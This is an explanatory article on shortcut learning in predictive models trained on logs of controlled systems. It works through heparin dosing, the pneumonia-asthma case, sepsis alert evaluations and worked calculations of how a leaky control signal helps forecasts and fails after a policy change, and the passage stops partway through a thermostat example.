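# Shortcut learning from confounded control signals

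## What a logged control tells a predictor

Shortcut learning from confounded control signals is a fault in predictive models that learn from records of a system that was already being controlled. For example, a doctor adjusts a drug, or a thermostat adjusts a boiler, and the log records both the adjustments and what happened next. The adjustments carry information about the state of the system because they were reactions to it, often to signs that were never logged. A model can rely on this information and forecast well until someone chooses the adjustments differently.

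Heparin dosing is one example. Hospitals infuse heparin, a drug that slows clotting, into patients with life-threatening clots. New clots may form if the dose is too low, and the patient may bleed internally if it is too high. Staff monitor patients with the activated partial thromboplastin time (aPTT) test, which measures how many seconds a blood sample takes to clot. The tests are hours apart and the results arrive late, so a forecast between tests would be useful. Belogolovsky, Greenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Individualized Dosing Dynamics via Neural Eigen Decomposition*, built such a forecaster from 5,866 stretches of intensive-care records. Each contains the infusion rate over time, the occasional aPTT results and 42 other facts about the patient, such as weight and heart rate. Doctors had set the infusion rates using simple protocols and trial and error.

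Suppose a patient is on heparin, which lengthens clotting time, and a 10 a.m. test shows an aPTT of 60 seconds, which is where the doctor wants it. At 2 p.m. the doctor notices a swollen calf, suspects that the blood is clotting too readily again, and raises the infusion, but nobody enters the swelling in the database. Given the morning result and the raised infusion, a model trained on thousands of such episodes forecasts a short clotting time for the 4 p.m. test, perhaps 45 seconds. The forecast will often be right because the doctor's suspicion often was. The model associates a higher dose with faster clotting, the reverse of heparin's effect, and this association makes its forecasts more accurate.

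Then the hospital starts using a program that raises infusion rates on a fixed schedule. Rates now go up even for patients whose clotting is already well controlled, and the model forecasts short clotting times for them too. If the program uses these forecasts to set doses, it will add more heparin, and these patients may bleed.

### The terms

The infusion rate is a *control*, an input that a person or machine sets to influence a system. (This sense is unrelated to the control group of a clinical trial.) The *target* is the quantity the model must predict but cannot yet observe, here the aPTT at four o'clock. The *control policy* is the rule or habit, written or not, that the doctor followed in choosing infusion rates based on what they could see. Dose and clotting form a *feedback loop* because the dose changes the clotting, and the doctor sets the next dose in response.

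A *confounder*, such as the true state of the blood at two o'clock, influences both the control and the target but is missing from the model's inputs. Machine-learning papers often use the word loosely for any misleading feature; *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) recommends using it only in the causal sense. The *leak* is the information about the target that a control carries because somebody chose the control in reaction to the target or something tied to it. A *shortcut* is a prediction rule, such as "the infusion went up, so expect fast clotting", that works for the process that produced the training data but relies on a relation that can change.

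Researchers usually judge a forecaster on *held-out data*, records they set aside before training. A common score is the *mean squared error*, the average of the squared differences between predictions and true values:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2$$

Belogolovsky and colleagues held out 30 percent of the heparin records for testing. On those records, repeating the last aPTT result gave a mean squared error of 613, and their model gave 411. These correspond to typical errors of about 25 seconds and about 20 seconds.

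Those held-out records come from the same database as the training records, and doctors chose the doses in the same ways. They are *same-policy data*, meaning data produced under the control policy that produced the training set. *Changed-policy data* come from the same system after people or machines start choosing controls differently. The drop from 613 to 411 was measured on same-policy data, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from pharmacology and how much from doctors' habits. It also doesn't establish that the heparin records contain a leak at all. Belogolovsky and colleagues raise the possibility of a leak in general terms, using the example of a physician who treats according to some "off-charts" measure, and they test it only in simulation.

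### Effect and origin

A predictor can infer two things from a raised heparin dose: the extra drug will slow clotting over the coming hours, and somebody saw a reason to give more. A nurse who hears that the doctor has just raised the dose is right to suspect trouble. But that inference depends on who is choosing the dose, and it may become false when someone else takes over. The drug's effect on clotting depends on the drug and the body, so it remains a valid basis for prediction after such a change.

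A little probability makes the split exact. Write $s$ for the state that the decision-maker saw and the model does not, $u$ for the control and $y$ for the target, and leave out the inputs that both share. A model that fits the log well learns

$$p(y \mid u) = \sum_s p(y \mid s, u)\, p(s \mid u), \qquad p(s \mid u) = \frac{p(u \mid s)\, p(s)}{p(u)}$$

The factor $p(y \mid s,u)$ is the effect: what the control does to a system in a given state. The factor $p(s \mid u)$ is the origin: which states tend to lie behind a given control. The control policy, $p(u \mid s)$, sits inside it. If somebody instead imposes the control, whatever the usual policy would have done, the control is no longer evidence about the state, and the correct forecast becomes

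$$p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(u)) = \sum_s p(y \mid s, u)\, p(s)$$

This is a *what-if prediction*. It differs from the forecast learned from the log only in using $p(s)$ in place of $p(s \mid u)$.

A proof in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) contains about the smallest possible example. A demonstrator sees a fair coin flip, $Z$, and sets the action $A$ equal to it. The log records the action and the outcome $Y$ but not the coin flip. The outcome takes its value from the action in one world and from the coin flip in another, where the action has no effect.

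| | Outcome copies the action | Outcome copies the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the log with $A=0, Y=0$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share of the log with $A=1, Y=1$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance of $Y=1$ when somebody imposes $A=1$ | 1 | 1/2 |

The logs are identical, so neither more data of this kind nor a larger network would help distinguish the two worlds. Both actions occur equally often, so the problem isn't a lack of variety. The rule "the outcome equals the action" has a mean squared error of zero on either log. If someone chooses the action at random in the world where the coin decides the outcome, the rule's error rises to 0.5. Ignoring the action and always guessing one half would give an error of 0.25.

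A leak can occur with or without a third variable that affects both the control and the target. No third variable is needed if the doctor reacts to the target itself, for example by noticing signs of the present clotting time before the model receives the next test result. Clotting then affects the dose, and the dose affects clotting a little later. The model can infer from the dose the clotting state that prompted it, which means predicting a cause from its effect.

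The control and the target can also share a hidden cause. Belogolovsky and colleagues mention a pilot who changes course because of a storm that does not appear on the radar. Suppose the target is the arrival time. The storm affects both the course and the arrival time, and the course also affects the arrival time, but the arrival time does not affect the course. A model that never sees the storm will learn that such turns add more time than the extra miles explain. *Do-JEPA* (2026) describes the same structure for world models, which are learned models that predict how a system or scene changes from its current state and an action. If a hidden cause influences both the behaviour policy and the scene, the model can fit the logs by attributing the outcome to the wrong variable, and this mistake will not show up in its prediction error.

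The two patterns become harder to tell apart over time. The clotting state at two o'clock influences both the dose at two and the test result at four, so when the four o'clock result is the target, the clotting state is a hidden common cause, like the storm. The two cases still need different measurements to close the leak, an extra blood test for the patient and a better radar for the plane.

Logged controls from a feedback loop don't always reveal information missing from the model's other inputs. If a thermostat sets a boiler using one thermometer, and the model gets the same readings, the boiler setting gives the model no further information about the reason for that setting. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) states more generally that forecasts learned from logs match the results of imposed actions if no unobserved confounder links the data-collecting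 policy to the dynamics and the log covers the actions in question. By its account, fully instrumented simulators and many tabletop robot setups meet these conditions. A hospital ward probably doesn't, because doctors can act on things they see in patients but don't record.

Engineers who can run experiments sometimes build the distinction into the control. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) writes the input as $u = f + c$, where the controller computes $f$ from past outputs and the experimenter adds $c$ independently of all noise. Only $f$ can carry the leak, and it can bias an ordinary least-squares fit. Most logs can't be split this way because they contain no known $c$.

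Schulam and Saria (2017), in *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, measured how much the treatment policy in the training records affects a medical risk score. They simulated patients under different policies, trained models on each set of records, and scored the same test patients on a scale from 0 to 1. When the training records came from policy B instead of policy A, an ordinary model's scores moved by 0.083 on average, while those of a counterfactual model, trained to predict the patient's course without treatment, moved by 0.001. The ordinary model's scores moved because it was predicting outcomes under usual care, which differed between the two policies. This is not a leak in the sense used here, because neither policy used information outside the record. The counterfactual model assumes, among other things, that there are no unrecorded confounders. Under a third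 policy that broke its assumptions, its scores moved by 0.128. Training a model to predict the course without treatment is therefore not enough if the record lacks what the decision-makers knew. Schulam and Saria add that data alone cannot test these assumptions.

### Neither overfitting nor a changed system

A model overfits when it memorises chance features of its training set, such as one patient's unusual reading. Held-out patients don't share those features, so the held-out error is well above the training error, and more data usually helps. A leak recurs in every record that the same policy produces, so the held-out error falls along with the training error, and more data only reinforces the shortcut. Belogolovsky and colleagues call both problems "overfitting", but they note that validation data that share the confounding offer little protection. In their dosing simulation, the conventional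 networks that did best under the old policy did worst under a new one.

The system's own dynamics can also change. If the patient's liver fails, or the pharmacy switches to a more potent product, the same dose has a different effect. This changes $p(y \mid s,u)$, so even a model that had learned the drug's original effect perfectly would now predict incorrectly. A new control policy changes $p(u \mid s)$ but not the drug's effect, so a model that has learned the effect does not need to relearn it. Both changes can happen at once, as when a hospital adopts a new protocol and begins to admit sicker patients, but they still require different repairs.

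### Where the idea comes from

The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that a model's success in short-term forecasting is no evidence that it can predict the results of a new policy. Under a steady policy, inflation and output can look like a stable trade-off, even though a sustained rise in inflation would produce no extra output. In Lucas's account, people adapt to the new policy and so change the system itself, which makes the mechanism not quite a leak. He credited Marschak and Tinbergen with anticipating much of the criticism. In the same year, Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (1976), surveyed how engineers fit models to machinery that runs under feedback. They showed that a naive correlation method can return the inverse of the controller instead of the system, much like concluding from thermostat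 records that heating makes houses cold. They also showed that other methods succeed on such data. Enqvist still teaches both results in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10*. The difficulty also arises with neural networks, and *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) warns that fitting input to output directly can require a correct noise model to avoid bias from feedback. Deep learning came to the problem from image recognition. In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues brought together failures known by names such as "dataset bias" and "Clever Hans effect" and called them shortcut learning. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, an essay of the same year by Jacobsen, Geirhos and Michaelis, illustrates it with a network that learned to tell stars from moons by their position in the picture. The shortcut also worked on new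 pictures with the same layout, so it was exposed only when the layout changed.

A control fits awkwardly into that last tradition. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, assume that the misleading factor, such as an image's background, is correlated with the label but has no causal connection to it. Steinmann and colleagues call a correlation spurious when it ties the target to a feature that is irrelevant to the task. In both cases, a designer can try to make the model ignore the feature entirely. But a heparin dose affects clotting, so a model that ignored it would be useless for choosing doses. The repair has to keep some of the information in the dose and discard the rest, although both are contained in the same number.

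## Finding out how the control was chosen and what the prediction is for

To separate a dose's effect from the reasons for giving it, an analyst first needs facts that are usually missing from the log. These come from reading the dosing protocol, asking staff when they depart from it, and finding out what the timestamps mean. They show where a leak could arise, but whether the leak is a fault depends on how people will use the forecasts.

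### Five questions about the control

1. Who or what set the control? One log often mixes several decision-makers. A boiler may follow its thermostat all week and a caretaker's judgement on Sundays, so the same heating level can have two origins. If the log shows who was in charge at each moment, that column is worth keeping.

2. What did they see that the model lacks? The most direct way to find out is to go through a few dozen past decisions with the people who made them, and write down every reason that has no column in the data. In the heparin example, the swollen calf would go on this list. If the list stays empty, the control reveals nothing new about the state of the system.

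3. When did the control enter the record, relative to the target and to the moment of the forecast? Suppose a chart files events by the hour, and a nurse changes an infusion at 4:50 after reading the result of the four o'clock test. The chart lists both under four o'clock. A model trained on that chart learns to forecast a result from somebody's reaction to the same result.

4. Can the control affect the target? A heparin dose can, so it has to stay among the model's inputs. Ordering a blood test doesn't change an infection. A test order is therefore not a control in the strict sense, though it can give away a doctor's suspicion in the same manner, and a designer who removes it loses no treatment effect.

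5. What could change the policy? Candidates include a new protocol, a drug shortage, a move to another hospital and the forecasts themselves, once people start acting on them.

### Why correlations cannot stand in for the answers

An analyst with a large log might hope to skip the interviews and compute how strongly each column correlates with the others. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated simple feedback loops in which such a table points almost exactly the wrong way. The simplest loop works like a heated room. Let $P$ be the room's temperature, measured from the desired level, $O$ the heater's output and $D$ the push that the weather gives the temperature:

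$$P = O + D, \qquad \frac{dO}{dt} = -kP$$

The heater's output rises while the room is too cold and falls while it is too warm. The heater has no weather sensor. Kennaway let $D$ vary at random through a million time steps, with $k = 100$, and obtained these correlations:

| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Heating and room temperature | Yes | 0.002 |
| Weather and room temperature | Yes | 0.043 |
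| Heating and weather | No | −0.999 |

In these runs, anything smaller than about 0.05 is indistinguishable from zero.

The −0.999 correlation arises because the controller holds $P$ near zero, so $O$ stays close to $-D$. Heating and temperature are uncorrelated because the second equation makes the temperature proportional to the heating's rate of change, and over a long run a bounded quantity does not correlate with its own rate of change. The integral of $x\,\dot{x}$ from $a$ to $b$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}[x(b)^2 - x(a)^2]$, which stays bounded however long the run, so the average of $x\,\dot{x}$ shrinks to zero.

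Suppose a model has to estimate the weather from the heating log. The heating accounts for 99.8 percent of the variance in the weather, but all of that is due to leakage. If a tenant turns the heater up by hand, the model's estimate will wrongly indicate a cold snap. An analyst who wants to predict the room's temperature instead might discard the heating as irrelevant, even though it is the only input anyone can set.

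A longer log does not change these figures, and measuring most of the weather helps little. When Kennaway left only a tenth of the disturbance's variance unmeasured, the sum of the heating and the measured weather had a correlation of 0.132 with the temperature. The unmeasured part was still about seven times as large as the temperature swings that the controller let through. The pattern of correlations changed when disturbances were too fast for the controller to follow. The correlations in the table therefore depend on how well the controller keeps up as well as on what the heating does.

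These are idealised loops, and Kennaway describes the work as theoretical. Doctors who get a clotting result every few hours have much looser control, so a hospital's table would probably be less extreme, but it would still mix the drug's effect with the doctors' skill. The closed-loop methods that Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström surveyed can do better, but only if the user already knows which signal is the control. To detect an unknown controller, Kennaway recommends disturbing a variable that ought to move and seeing whether something holds it steady. A candle placed next to a thermostat cools the rest of the room, which would baffle anyone who had the temperature records but didn't know about the thermostat.

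### One pneumonia model, four uses

In the mid-1990s, a project in the United States trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. A program that learned readable rules found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their risk fell below average. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

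The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the researchers judged them too risky and chose logistic regression, a simpler method with readable weights. They knew how to correct the asthma error in a network, but not what other errors of that kind it contained. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable model to records of 14,199 of these patients, about 11 percent of whom died, and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, and the researchers suspect the same cause. A missing result for one kidney-related blood test appeared protective too, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy.

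The asthma pattern is not quite a leak, because the model's 46 inputs include asthma but not intensive care, and the doctors needed no hidden information to act on a patient's asthma. Asthma stands in for the missing control, so the forecast still depends on the control policy. The patient may also be a second decision-maker. According to the abstract of *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, asthmatics probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek care sooner. If so, part of the pattern would remain even if the hospitals changed their admission rules.

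An insurer wants to know how many pneumonia patients will die under the care that hospitals now give. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the unrepaired model is correct for this actuarial use but must be repaired before anyone uses it to decide treatment. A repaired model would overstate deaths among asthmatics under current care.

The same reasoning strongly supports using a true leak. On data collected under the same policy, the average of the target given everything known, including the control, has the lowest mean squared error, so no forecast that discards part of that information can beat it. On the heparin ward, the forecast can reflect the swollen calf only through the dose. A model restricted to the drug's effect would forecast slower clotting, week after week, for patients whose blood was clotting too fast. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual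 prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2025) points out that what-if prediction requires stronger assumptions than ordinary prediction, so it isn't automatically the more cautious choice. An ordinary forecast needs the policy and the patients to stay as they were, and the hospital can watch for changes in both. Using the leak is legitimate here, provided that nobody changes treatment because of the forecast.

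**Forecasting after a policy change.** Suppose the hospital stops sending asthmatics to intensive care, or a hospital with different habits adopts the model. Boyer and colleagues would ideally retrain the model on data from the new setting, and they treat adapting the old data as a stopgap. In the notation used earlier, with $s$ for the state that only the decision-maker saw, the forecast needed after the change is

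$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid u) = \sum_s p(y \mid s, u)\, p_{\text{new}}(s \mid u)$$

The old leak, $p(s \mid u)$, no longer belongs in the forecast. The new policy may also have a leak, and a model retrained on the new records can legitimately use it. Before those records exist, the what-if prediction is the right forecast if the new policy uses no information that the model lacks, as with a fixed dosing schedule, because $p_{\text{new}}(s \mid u)$ then reduces to $p(s)$. If the new decision-maker will see information that the model lacks, we can't learn from the old log how they will react to it.

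**What-if prediction.** A doctor asks how likely a particular asthmatic is to die if sent home. Using a leak is never legitimate here, because the question supposes a choice without the usual reasons for making it. Boyer and colleagues base their what-if estimates on three assumptions: patients who received a treatment had the same outcomes they would have had if somebody had imposed it, the training data include every confounder, and every kind of patient had some chance of receiving the treatment.

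The last of these is difficult with the pneumonia records. If nearly all asthmatics went to intensive care, a model has hardly any who stayed at home to learn from. Caruana and colleagues propose deleting the asthma term or having experts redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, but the experts would have to decide by how much. Schulam and Saria note that training only on untreated patients doesn't solve the problem, because they differ from the patients doctors treat.

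The pneumonia project's forecasts were meant to help decide who got a hospital bed, which would have made them part of the control policy. If hospitals had sent asthmatics home because of their low risk scores, those patients would have lost the intensive care that kept their scores low, and the resulting deaths would have exposed the error. An error in the opposite direction can go unnoticed, because if doctors give up on patients whom a model wrongly rates as hopeless, those patients die and the model looks accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) discusses this danger.

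A leak can also cause advice to escalate. If a program sets heparin doses from leaky forecasts, each increase can produce a more alarming forecast, which leads to another increase. Advice about which control to choose should therefore rest on the control's effect alone. A leak is less dangerous in an alert that only prompts someone to look at a patient, but it can make the alert pointless, because the person who receives it may be the source of the information.

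### Sepsis alerts and what the doctors already knew

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large supplier of electronic medical records, sells a model that scores each inpatient's risk from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. The original version included antibiotics among its inputs. But doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, before the patient meets the formal criteria. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how well the model ranked patients before doctors had acted.

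The study used 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. It measured the model's performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a high AUROC and still produce mostly false alarms.

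For each hospitalisation, Kamran and colleagues took the highest score before a cutoff, and compared three cutoffs. The strictest was when the patient met the sepsis criteria or when staff first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, whichever came first. They treated such an order as a sign that clinicians had recognised the problem. They also built a baseline model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders.

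| Scores counted | Epic model, AUROC | Baseline model, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | not reported |
| Before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 0.51 |

In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the criteria were met, and the median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before. The AUROC was 0.53 with the cutoff at the blood culture alone and 0.61 with the cutoff at fluids alone, which fits the idea that doctors order cultures when they strongly suspect infection. Jenna Wiens, the study's senior researcher, suspects that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions*.

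However, the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 overstates the leak, because an earlier cutoff also leaves the model with less data. The median sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the earlier cutoff, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. The baseline model, which could not use orders, still lost 0.09, while the Epic model lost 0.15. As a crude estimate, then, the clinicians' orders account for about 0.06 of the fall, and the earlier, sparser data accounts for the rest.

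No policy changed in this study. An administrator could properly have used the doctors' orders to forecast the number of sepsis cases. But the alerts went to clinicians. After an earlier study, TechTarget reported a statement from Epic that described the model's purpose as finding "the harder to recognize patients who otherwise might have been missed", and the relevant figure for that purpose is 0.47.

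In reply to the Michigan study, Epic said that several organisations had studied the same model in settings with different workflows and published benefits, according to Becker's Hospital Review. These included 44 percent lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner, without an increase in antibiotic use. Epic did not dispute the AUROC figures in that reply. It cited patient outcomes, which are the right measure for advice that alters the policy, since an alert might speed up treatment even when a doctor already suspects sepsis. But the evidence for the mortality figure is weak. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trace a 44 percent reduction to a before-and-after study that identified sepsis from billing codes. Staff who pay more attention to sepsis may record more mild cases,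 which lowers the death rate among recorded cases without saving anyone.

In 2022, before the Michigan study came out, Epic released a second version of the model, which hospitals can retrain on their own records and which has performed much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. At Michigan it fell only from 0.82 to 0.80. Dutta and colleagues applied Kamran and colleagues' method to 198,494 encounters in another hospital group and reported no significant loss before treatment, although the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order.

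These figures suggest that the new version depends much less on clinicians' suspicions, but they aren't directly comparable with 0.47. The newer studies include emergency patients who went home the same day, most of whom are easy to rank as low-risk. Dutta and colleagues found an overall AUROC of 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The result also depends on the scoring method. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version without local retraining. They got 0.86 when they took the peak score from each hospitalisation, but 0.62 when they judged predictions hour by hour.

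The alerts were live during the study by Wong and colleagues, who acknowledge that this may have changed when doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, and so inflated the accuracy. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis, which is some reassurance. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. But doctors' decisions still affect the target, because Sepsis-3, the main definition in all three newer studies, uses orders for cultures and antibiotics to identify a suspected infection. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected or treated therefore counts as not having sepsis, and an alert that correctly identified that patient would count as a false alarm.

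## Calculating what the leak gains and costs

The sepsis study could only roughly separate the effect of the doctors' orders from the effect of having less data early on. In an invented system with known equations, how much a leak helps and how much it harms can be calculated exactly. The simplest such system has one target, one independent reading of it and one control.

### A forecast with two inputs

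Suppose a model has to estimate a patient's clotting time at this moment. Let $Y$ be the clotting time relative to the average, in units that give it mean 0 and variance 1. The model sees a quick but inaccurate bedside reading $X$ and the change $U$ that a doctor has just made to the heparin infusion:

$$X = Y + e, \qquad U = \kappa Y + b$$

The error $e$ has variance 0.5. The slope $\kappa$, which describes the control policy, is −0.8 in the training records, meaning that the doctor raises the infusion when the blood clots too fast and lowers it when the blood clots too slowly. The term $b$ covers everything else that moves the dose, such as rounding and personal habit, and its variance $\tau^2$ is 0.16. Engineers call this remaining variation *excitation*. Both $e$ and $b$ have mean zero and are independent of $Y$ and of each other. The new dose has had no time to act, so $U$ has no effect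 on $Y$, and anything the model learns from $U$ is leak.

A linear forecast $\hat{Y} = \alpha X + \beta U$ has the mean squared error

$$(1-\alpha-\beta\kappa)^2 + 0.5\,\alpha^2 + 0.16\,\beta^2$$

The first term comes from the part of $Y$ that the forecast gets wrong, and the other two from the noise in the inputs. Write $m$ for $1-\alpha-\beta\kappa$. Setting the derivatives with respect to $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to zero gives $\alpha = 2m$ and $\beta = \kappa m/0.16 = -5m$. Substituting these into the definition of $m$ gives $m = 1 - 2m - 4m$, so $m = 1/7$ and

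$$\alpha = \tfrac{2}{7}, \qquad \beta = -\tfrac{5}{7}$$

The model relies more on the doctor than on the bedside reading, which is correct for these records because dividing $U$ by −0.8 gives an estimate of $Y$ whose noise has variance 0.25, half that of the noise in the reading.

Now let the policy change to a new slope $\kappa'$ while the model keeps its weights. The noise terms still add up to 6/49, but $m$ becomes $5(1+\kappa')/7$, so the error is

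$$\text{MSE}(\kappa') = \frac{25(1+\kappa')^2 + 6}{49}$$

The next table compares this with three alternatives. The forecast from $X$ alone uses its own best weight, 2/3. The retrained model has the same two inputs but learns its weights from records made under the new policy.

| New slope $\kappa'$ | Original model | $X$ alone | Always guessing the mean | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.122 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.108 |
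| −0.8 (training policy) | 0.143 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.143 |
| −0.5 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.219 |
| 0 | 0.633 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.333 |
| +0.8 | 1.776 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.143 |

Under the training policy, the control cuts the error from 0.333 to 0.143, a reduction of 57 percent. If a fixed schedule then replaces the doctor's judgement, the slope becomes 0 and the error rises to 0.633, nearly twice that of the bedside reading alone. Only 0.082 of this comes from the noise that $U$ now adds. Most of the rest arises because the model learned a weight of 2/7 for the reading, and the best weight is now 2/3. Deleting the control from the formula at that point would therefore lower the error only to 0.551, and someone would still have to refit the weight on $X$.

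When the slope flips to +0.8, the forecast averages $-\tfrac{2}{7}Y$, so it tends to be too high when the clotting time is low and too low when it is high. Its error is 1.776, which is worse than ignoring both inputs. The control is still informative, since a retrained model would get back to 0.143, but the original model uses it with the wrong sign.

The control improves on $X$ alone only when $25(1+\kappa')^2 + 6$ is less than $49/3$, which holds for slopes between about −1.64 and −0.36. The doctor's reaction can therefore weaken to about 45 percent of its old strength, or double, without the control doing harm. The error is lowest at a slope of −1, where the forecast picks up all of $Y$ and only the noise terms remain. At slopes above about +0.31, guessing the mean is better than using the model.

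A policy can also become more erratic without changing its slope. If new doctors react to clotting just as strongly but vary more for other reasons, the model does worse than one using $X$ alone once the variance of $b$ exceeds 0.53, a little over three times its training value.

No sensible heparin protocol would reverse the slope, so for this drug the row for slope 0 is the more realistic warning. Reversals are easier to imagine in other settings. For example, a shop that used to discount slow-selling goods might start discounting its most popular ones to attract customers. Belogolovsky and colleagues used the same slopes, −0.8 and +0.8, in one of their simulations and present them as an extreme case.

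The result does not depend on these particular numbers. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) analyse an almost identical system in which both inputs have noise of variance 1. Their formulas give an error of 0.333 for a model trained and tested at slope 1, and 1.222 for the same model tested at slope −1. They also prove that a model trained at any slope except 0 does worse than a forecast without inputs at some other slope. Their proof scores probability forecasts, but the same holds for squared error, because the error is a parabola in $\kappa'$ and grows without limit as long as $\beta$ is not zero.

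### Why a sharper reaction makes the model more fragile

The gain depends on how closely the control follows the target. A doctor who adjusts every dose by the same rule leaves little excitation, so $\tau^2$ is small. The next table shows results from refitting the model for four values of $\tau^2$ with the training slope held at −0.8, including the limit in which the dose follows the clotting time exactly.

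| $\tau^2$ | Weight on $X$ | Weight on $U$ | Error under the training policy | Error at slope 0 | Error at slope +0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.500 | −0.313 | 0.250 | 0.438 | 0.750 |
| 0.16 | 0.286 | −0.714 | 0.143 | 0.633 | 1.776 |
| 0.04 | 0.105 | −1.053 | 0.053 | 0.850 | 3.066 |
| 0 (limit) | 0 | −1.250 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Down the table, the training error falls to zero while the error after the flip rises to 4. A control that tracks the target more closely is better evidence, so least squares moves weight onto it and away from the bedside reading. After the flip, the model relies on an input that now points the wrong way and gives too little weight to the reading that could have corrected the forecast. In the limit, the forecast is $-1.25\,U$, which equals $Y$ exactly under the old policy and $-Y$ under the new one. Every forecast under the new policy therefore misses by $2Y$,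 and the average of $(2Y)^2$ is 4.

With $r = 0.64/\tau^2$, which measures how much the control reveals about the target, the two errors are

$$\text{training} = \frac{1}{3+r}, \qquad \text{after the flip} = \frac{(1+2r)^2 + 2 + r}{(3+r)^2}$$

As $r$ grows, the first falls and the second rises. A very low error on logged data can therefore be suspicious when one of the inputs is a control.

When the reaction weakens, the control stops helping at about the same point in all four rows, once the slope has shrunk to between 42 and 47 percent of its training value. The room for a stronger reaction shrinks as the policy becomes more consistent. With $\tau^2 = 0.64$, the slope can reach −2.82 before the control does harm, but in the limit it can reach only −1.26. So if a policy was consistent, even a moderate increase in how strongly people react can make the control harm the forecasts.

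### What the example leaves out

In these calculations, a policy change alters only the relation between $U$ and $Y$. Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, study the same kind of change in models that diagnose a disease from a measurement such as a heart trace. They find that also giving the model a fact about the patient that is merely correlated with the disease can make it do better or worse when the correlation shifts, depending on the size of the shift. The range from −1.64 to −0.36 is an exact version of that finding for one system.

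The advice is different if the extra fact is a cause of the disease. For example, a high body mass index can lead to thickening of the heart muscle. Blaas and colleagues simulated a case in which the extra fact was true of 40 percent of the training population, and then made it more common. A model without that input did worse than random guessing once the share passed 80 percent, while a model with it performed as well as before. This is another reason to keep controls that affect the target among the inputs.

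Blaas and colleagues also point out that the first kind of change requires the disease to stay equally common, which they consider unrealistic in healthcare. The heparin example is similar, because $Y$ keeps a variance of 1 whatever the doctor does. But if the dose works, a better or worse policy changes how much clotting times vary. A system that runs through time can include both the control's effect and this change in the target.

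### Heating that seems to cool

Let $y(t)$ be a room's temperature at time $t$, measured from the desired level, and $u(t)$ the heater's output, measured from its usual level. The room and its thermostat follow these equations:

$$y(t+1) = 0.95\,y(t) + 0.3\,u(t) + w(t), \qquad u(t) = -0.5\,y(t) + b(t)$$

The room keeps 95 percent of any temperature deviation from one step to the next, and each extra unit of heating warms it by 0.3. The weather, $w$, has variance 0.3375, and $b$, the adjustments that people make for reasons unrelated to the temperature, has variance 0.25. The variance of the temperature then settles at 1. The heating has a variance of $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$, and its covariance with the current temperature is −0.5.

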